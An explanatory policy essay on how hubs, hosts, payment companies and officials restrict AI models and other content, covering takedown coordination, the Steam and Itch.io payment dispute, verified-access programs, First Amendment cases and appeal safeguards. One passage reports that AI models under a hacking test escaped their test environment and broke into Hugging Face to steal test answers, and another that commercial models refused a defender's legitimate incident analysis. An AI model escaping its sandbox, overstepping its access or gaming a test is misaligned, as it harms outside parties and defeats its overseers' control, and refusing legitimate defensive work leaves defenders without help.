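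File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent are harder to police because there is no hub to notify. Many of the sites that British courts blocked held only the information people needed to find films on such a network. Courts could take the same approach to sites that list models. This would make the models harder to find, but people who already had the information could still share them.

A file on such a network stays available only while enough people keep sharing it. If each person with a complete copy is online 20% of the time, the chance that at least one is online at a given moment is about 99% with 20 people and 36% with two. A famous uncensored model would therefore easily stay available, while a model of someone's classmate might soon become hard to get, though its maker could still send it directly to friends.

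### Acting in several countries at once

The British results suggest that regulators should close many routes at once instead of one after another. A ban at the hub with 80% of users cut use by 32%. If regulators in several countries also persuaded smaller hubs with another 15% of users to ban the same models, and only 20% of the users of all these hubs found a remaining route, use would fall by 95% × (1 − 20%) = 76%.

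In 2025, Tensor.Art happened to restrict models of celebrities two months after Civitai did. 404 Media reported that the models' makers were "running out of easy hosting options". But they could still use Hugging Face, which already hosted thousands of the models.

Police have tried coordinated action against services that knock websites offline for a fee. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 such services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of them had registered a spare address six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, the spare address was among the million most popular websites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a later global operation that came in two waves. Some operators gave up, and some promised to return but never did. Those who came back after the second wave got new addresses working faster than after the first, presumably because they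 had prepared for it.

Nudifier operators could prepare in the same way. A second round of closures is therefore likely to work better if it also targets something slower to replace than a web address, such as an operator's bank account.

Countries can act together without passing identical laws. Hugging Face has one set of files for most of the world, so if a European regulator persuades it to delete a model, Americans lose access to that copy too. By contrast, a block by British internet providers affects only their own customers. The EU already bans nudification systems, and in June Transformer reported that the UK had passed a law against distributing such tools but had not yet brought it into force. If hubs have to search for these models to satisfy one country, sharing the results with hubs elsewhere would take little extra work.

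Joint action by intermediaries helps much less when a model is dangerous even if only one person has it. If nine of ten hosts remove every copy and the tenth ignores all requests, a copy remains. Intermediaries are more likely to prevent that kind of harm if they act before the first public download, while there is only one copy to withhold.

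## Wrongful blocking and the limits on official pressure

A hub that holds back files before anyone has downloaded them will sometimes hold back harmless ones. As Hamdani explained, a host can be liable for what it leaves up but loses little by removing something useful. Payment companies have the same reason to be overcautious about the sites they serve. In July 2025 such companies pressured two online computer game shops, which hid or removed many adult games.

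### Adult games on Steam and Itch.io

Valve owns Steam, a large shop for PC games. Itch.io is a much smaller one where anyone can publish a game. In April 2025 Itch.io banned a game called *No Mercy*, which critics had condemned for its themes of rape and incest. On 11 July the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving gaming sites that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse.

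Collective Shout said it had found almost 500 other games on Steam tagged with rape or incest. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* points out that players assign Steam's tags, sometimes as a joke. Collective Shout didn't say whether anyone had played the games to check. Even an accurate tag can apply both to a game that glorifies abuse and to one in which a survivor describes it.

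Valve changed Steam's rules on 15 July and removed hundreds of games. On 23 July Itch.io went further and hid every page marked as adult from search and browsing, without warning the creators. Itch.io explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that Steam approves each page in advance and so knew roughly what it was selling, whereas Itch.io had more than two million pages and couldn't rely on users' tags to find the ones its payment companies objected to. It also said it was a small company with limited ability to "push back". Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its creators.

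One of the hidden games was *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager with an eating disorder. Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center, told 404 Media that some of the hidden games weren't sexual at all. People who had already bought a hidden game could still download it. About a week later, Itch.io made free adult games searchable again, while paid ones stayed hidden pending further talks with the payment companies.

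The card networks denied responsibility. Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. According to TweakTown's *Visa responds to backlash over its moral policing of video games*, Visa told a customer that it made no moral judgements about legal purchases and couldn't see which goods a shop was selling.

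Valve gave a different account in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, saying it had asked to speak to Mastercard but heard only from payment processors. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games. They rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which bans transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", thinks may damage its brand. Banks that don't act on complaints face penalties.

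Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a processor earns $20,000 a year from a shop's adult games and would face a $200,000 penalty if Mastercard objected to one of them. The processor is better off refusing them all if it thinks the chance of a penalty that year is more than one in ten, even if nobody at Mastercard has looked at any of the games. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that can also prohibit lawful ones. Valve also had nobody to appeal to, because the processors hadn't written the rule and Mastercard wouldn't discuss it.

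### The complaint about Mastercard's rules for adult sites

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had objected to similar vagueness two years earlier. Its *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), filed jointly with a coalition that included sex workers' groups, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate rules Mastercard had introduced in 2021. Banks had to register every adult site with Mastercard and certify that the site complied. The sites had to let Mastercard log in and view everything on request, and report flagged material every month. They could not offer, or even appear to offer, illegal content.

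The ACLU argued that Mastercard never clearly defined what was forbidden, so sites also banned lawful material that only looked non-consensual. It cited a survey of 105 adult content creators, 90% of whom said the policy had harmed them, for example through closed accounts or interrupted payments. The survey relied on creators' own accounts of what had happened to them, so it doesn't measure how much lawful material disappeared. The ACLU also said the policy had no demonstrated benefit, but it may have prevented some abuse even if no published evidence shows this.

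A more precise rule would have caused less wrongful blocking. Itch.io could not know what might damage Mastercard's brand, whereas Civitai could at least understand a ban on models of real people, even though that ban was broad enough to cover a model of Harrison Ford in a hat.

### Lawful uses of less restricted models

The harm from overblocking AI models depends on what people would have used them for. The best-documented example comes from Hugging Face's security team. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's computers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The team wanted an AI model to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

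Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried to analyze the incident log with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials mentioned in the log never left the company.

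Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Looser restrictions therefore made the attack possible and also helped with the defence.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, who had overseen AI policy for President Trump, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion in its disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising companies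 to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

The episode is better evidence for keeping open-weight models available than for keeping uncensored ones. The disclosure names Z.ai's own release, not a version with the refusals removed. A hub that deleted only altered versions would have left the team's tool in place, but a hub liable for any model a hacker might find useful could well have deleted GLM-5.2 too.

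Other people do need a model that won't refuse. A company that builds a filter for threats and hate speech needs thousands of examples, and a crime novelist may want a convincing blackmail letter. Some users can't send their data to an outside company or risk losing access. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but no one else could have switched off a copy running on their own computers.

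### Verified access as an alternative

AI companies can serve some of these users by checking who they are and relaxing the safeguards for them. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 refused by default to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw. It wrote one for a verified defender but still wouldn't test it on a live website. That testing required a more permissive model, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter checks.

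OpenAI launched this program before the attack on Hugging Face but added the company only afterwards. Timing is an important weakness of verified access. The basic tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers incident response and malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. A company that applied on the first day of a weekend attack might not get an answer until the attack was over. It would need to apply in advance, just as it would need to install an open model in advance.

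Individuals can join Anthropic's basic tier with a government identity document, but only organisations can apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. Anthropic keeps members' data, with exceptions for some organisations, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. It warns that its safeguards may still block some approved work.

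The security researcher Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the program to the checks banks make on their customers. A bank learns what is normal for a customer and looks into anything unusual. But security researchers routinely do things that would look suspicious from anyone else.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes a narrower exception. If Hugging Face had sent proof that the log came from its own computers and that its security team was asking, the provider could have relaxed its safeguards for that analysis alone. OpenMined, a non-profit, is still developing and testing technology for this. Such proof would not show what the person asking would do with the answer.

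Verified access could probably serve most established security teams, which weakens the claim that every uncensored model must stay freely available. It is much less useful to students, people in countries the American companies don't serve, and anyone whose data has to stay private.

### When official pressure becomes censorship

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so Mastercard can usually refuse payments for a lawful game for its own reasons. But officials can't threaten a company into suppressing speech that the government couldn't lawfully ban. The Supreme Court applied this principle to intermediaries in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers had followed up with visits.

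*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) concerned payment companies. Backpage was a classified advertising site. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, blamed its adult section for prostitution and sex trafficking. He had sued a similar site, Craigslist, in 2009 and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard as sheriff, demanding that they stop letting people use their cards to buy advertisements on Backpage. The letters referred to the federal law on money laundering. Both companies cut Backpage off within days.

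A federal appeals court ruled that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment and ordered him to stop. He could criticise Backpage and urge others to avoid it, but could not threaten the card companies with legal consequences. The court noted that some of the advertisements were lawful, and said a threat could be unconstitutional even if it was empty. The order applied only to Dart and his office, so the card companies could still refuse to do business with Backpage.

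In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the official had direct power over the companies. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating unlawful insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had endorsed. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them that her department would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also issued guidance urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with such groups.

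The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could enforce insurance law against Lloyd's and criticise the NRA as strongly as she liked, but she couldn't use her power over Lloyd's to punish the NRA for promoting guns, even though some of the insurance was unlawful.

Courts distinguish persuasion from a threat by looking at the wording and tone of the official's statement, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the statement as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. The letters that 47 attorneys general sent about deepfake tools in August 2025 look like persuasion, because their requests were nonbinding. But attorneys general can sue the companies they wrote to, so a sentence about possible investigations could have led a court to treat the letters as threats.

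How far these cases protect AI models is uncertain, because courts haven't decided whether publishing model weights counts as speech. An official can safely ask a host to drop a site that makes sexual images of children, because those images are already illegal. An official who threatened to investigate a hub unless it deleted every uncensored language model would take a much bigger legal risk, because people also use those models to write lawful fiction and political argument.

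These rulings are hard for a hobbyist to use. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to sue because they couldn't trace the removal of their posts to pressure from particular officials. A hobbyist whose model was removed would similarly have to show that the hub hadn't just applied its own policy. Even the NRA, which could afford expensive lawyers, waited six years for its Supreme Court ruling. In 2025, an appeals court then ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

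### Operation Choke Point and the reaction to it

Officials can also influence banks without naming a particular customer. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which aimed to stop fraudulent businesses by investigating the banks and processors that handled their payments. Levchenko and colleagues had suggested a similar approach to spam. But the department's subpoenas cited a 2011 list of "high risk" merchants from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main bank regulators. American Banker's *FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point Inconsequential, Watchdog Finds* notes that the list included payday lenders, gun dealers and pornography businesses, which are often lawful.

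The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) accused the regulator of targeting legal industries. It said officials had discussed how to make sure banks saw the list and would "get the message". A 2015 audit by the FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation "inconsequential" but found that some officials had not always followed FDIC policies, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role ‘Inconsequential’ to Operation Choke Point* (2015).

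The list may have mattered even if the FDIC did little else, because a bank that earns little from a pawnshop or a payday lender has no reason to find out whether its regulator wants it to close the account. American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters* reported that the agency's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships with such merchants, and called this a failure. The agency withdrew the list.

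President Trump cited the operation in the White House's *Executive Order 14331* (2025), signed on 7 August. The order directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad name will harm the bank, in ways that could lead banks to drop people for political reasons. It also directed them to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those that had broken the law. Under the order, banks should base decisions about customers on individual, objective assessments of risk.

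The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) turned part of this into a binding rule. Under it, they can no longer criticise a bank because of reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The Federal Register's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) says the rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It doesn't bind Mastercard, whose brand rule is a private version of reputation-risk regulation.

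Officials now press card networks both to drop some customers and to keep others. Two weeks after Trump's order, the attorneys general asked the networks to drop sellers of deepfake tools. In March 2026 the chairman of the FTC (2026) warned Visa that it might break consumer protection law if it refused customers over their political or religious views, or helped its member banks do so. He sent Stripe a similar letter. A bank can satisfy both demands if it drops a nudifier because the site breaks the law or has many disputed charges, and keeps a record of the evidence. A bank that dropped a hub because some of its three million models are controversial would find the decision harder to defend.

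### Safeguards and the delays they cause

Safeguards for uploaders can reduce wrongful blocking, but some also keep dangerous files online for longer. Suppose people download a new model 500 times a day. If the hub has to wait two weeks for a court order before removing it, people will download it another 7,000 times. If the model is dangerous even when only one person has it, even a one-day delay may be too long.

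A duty to give reasons would delay removals very little, because a host can remove a file first and explain the same day. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to tell uploaders why they removed something. But that duty wouldn't have helped Itch.io's creators much, because it doesn't cover the payment companies behind the decision. A useful explanation names the item and the rule it broke, and should come from the company that made the demand. If a model can help with a serious attack, the hub should keep the technical details private, since publishing them would draw attention to what the model can do.

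Appeals also come after removal. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to offer a free appeal that isn't decided by software alone. In the earlier screening example, a test flagged 67,300 models, most of them harmless. If a hub removed them all, one uploader in ten appealed, and each appeal took half an hour, reviewing the appeals would take two people a year. A hub could afford that, but appeals wouldn't help the many lawful uploaders who don't bother to file one.

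Published figures could reveal some of those mistakes without slowing down removals. A hub that removes 1,000 models and restores 20 after appeals may look accurate only because few people appealed. An outside reviewer could instead check 100 random removals. If 10 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Payment companies could publish similar figures for the merchants they drop.

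A restoration deadline is riskier. Under US copyright law, an uploader who disputes a complaint can have the material back within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. This protects uploaders from hosts that never answer, but if the same rule applied to dangerous models, a hub with too few reviewers would have to put some back online before anyone had checked them. Automatic restoration suits ordinary disputes, such as whether an image model imitates a real person. If the hub misses the deadline for a suspected attack tool, the case should go to an outside body while the file stays offline.

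The copyright procedure also requires uploaders who want their material back to give their name and address and agree that a court can hear the case. Under a similar rule for models, an anonymous uploader who wanted a model restored would have to become a responsible party. An uploader with a good reason to stay anonymous could give those details to an outside firm instead, as with an identity check.

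Some questions are too hard for a hub's staff to decide, such as whether a chemistry model is dangerous enough to ban. A court or specialist agency would have more authority but take longer. The hub could keep the file offline while it waits for a decision. If the government required the hold, American courts would probably want it to be short. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor could hold back a film only briefly before going to court, and had to prove there that the First Amendment did not protect the film.

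Hosts also need protection when they make an honest mistake. In the United States, Section 230 protects a host that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. In the EU, hosts don't lose their safe harbour just because they search for unlawful material in good faith. But protecting only removals would give hosts even more reason to remove anything doubtful. A host that reasonably checks a model and decides to keep it should have similar protection, provided it keeps a record of the check. Hosts could then act faster because they would have less to fear from either decision.

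Protection from lawsuits doesn't help a hub whose main fear is losing its card payments. A rule could instead require a payment company to name the material it objects to and give the hub, say, 30 days to respond before cutting it off. The delay would do little harm in most cases, because the hub could take a dangerous file offline immediately while the two companies argued about the rest.
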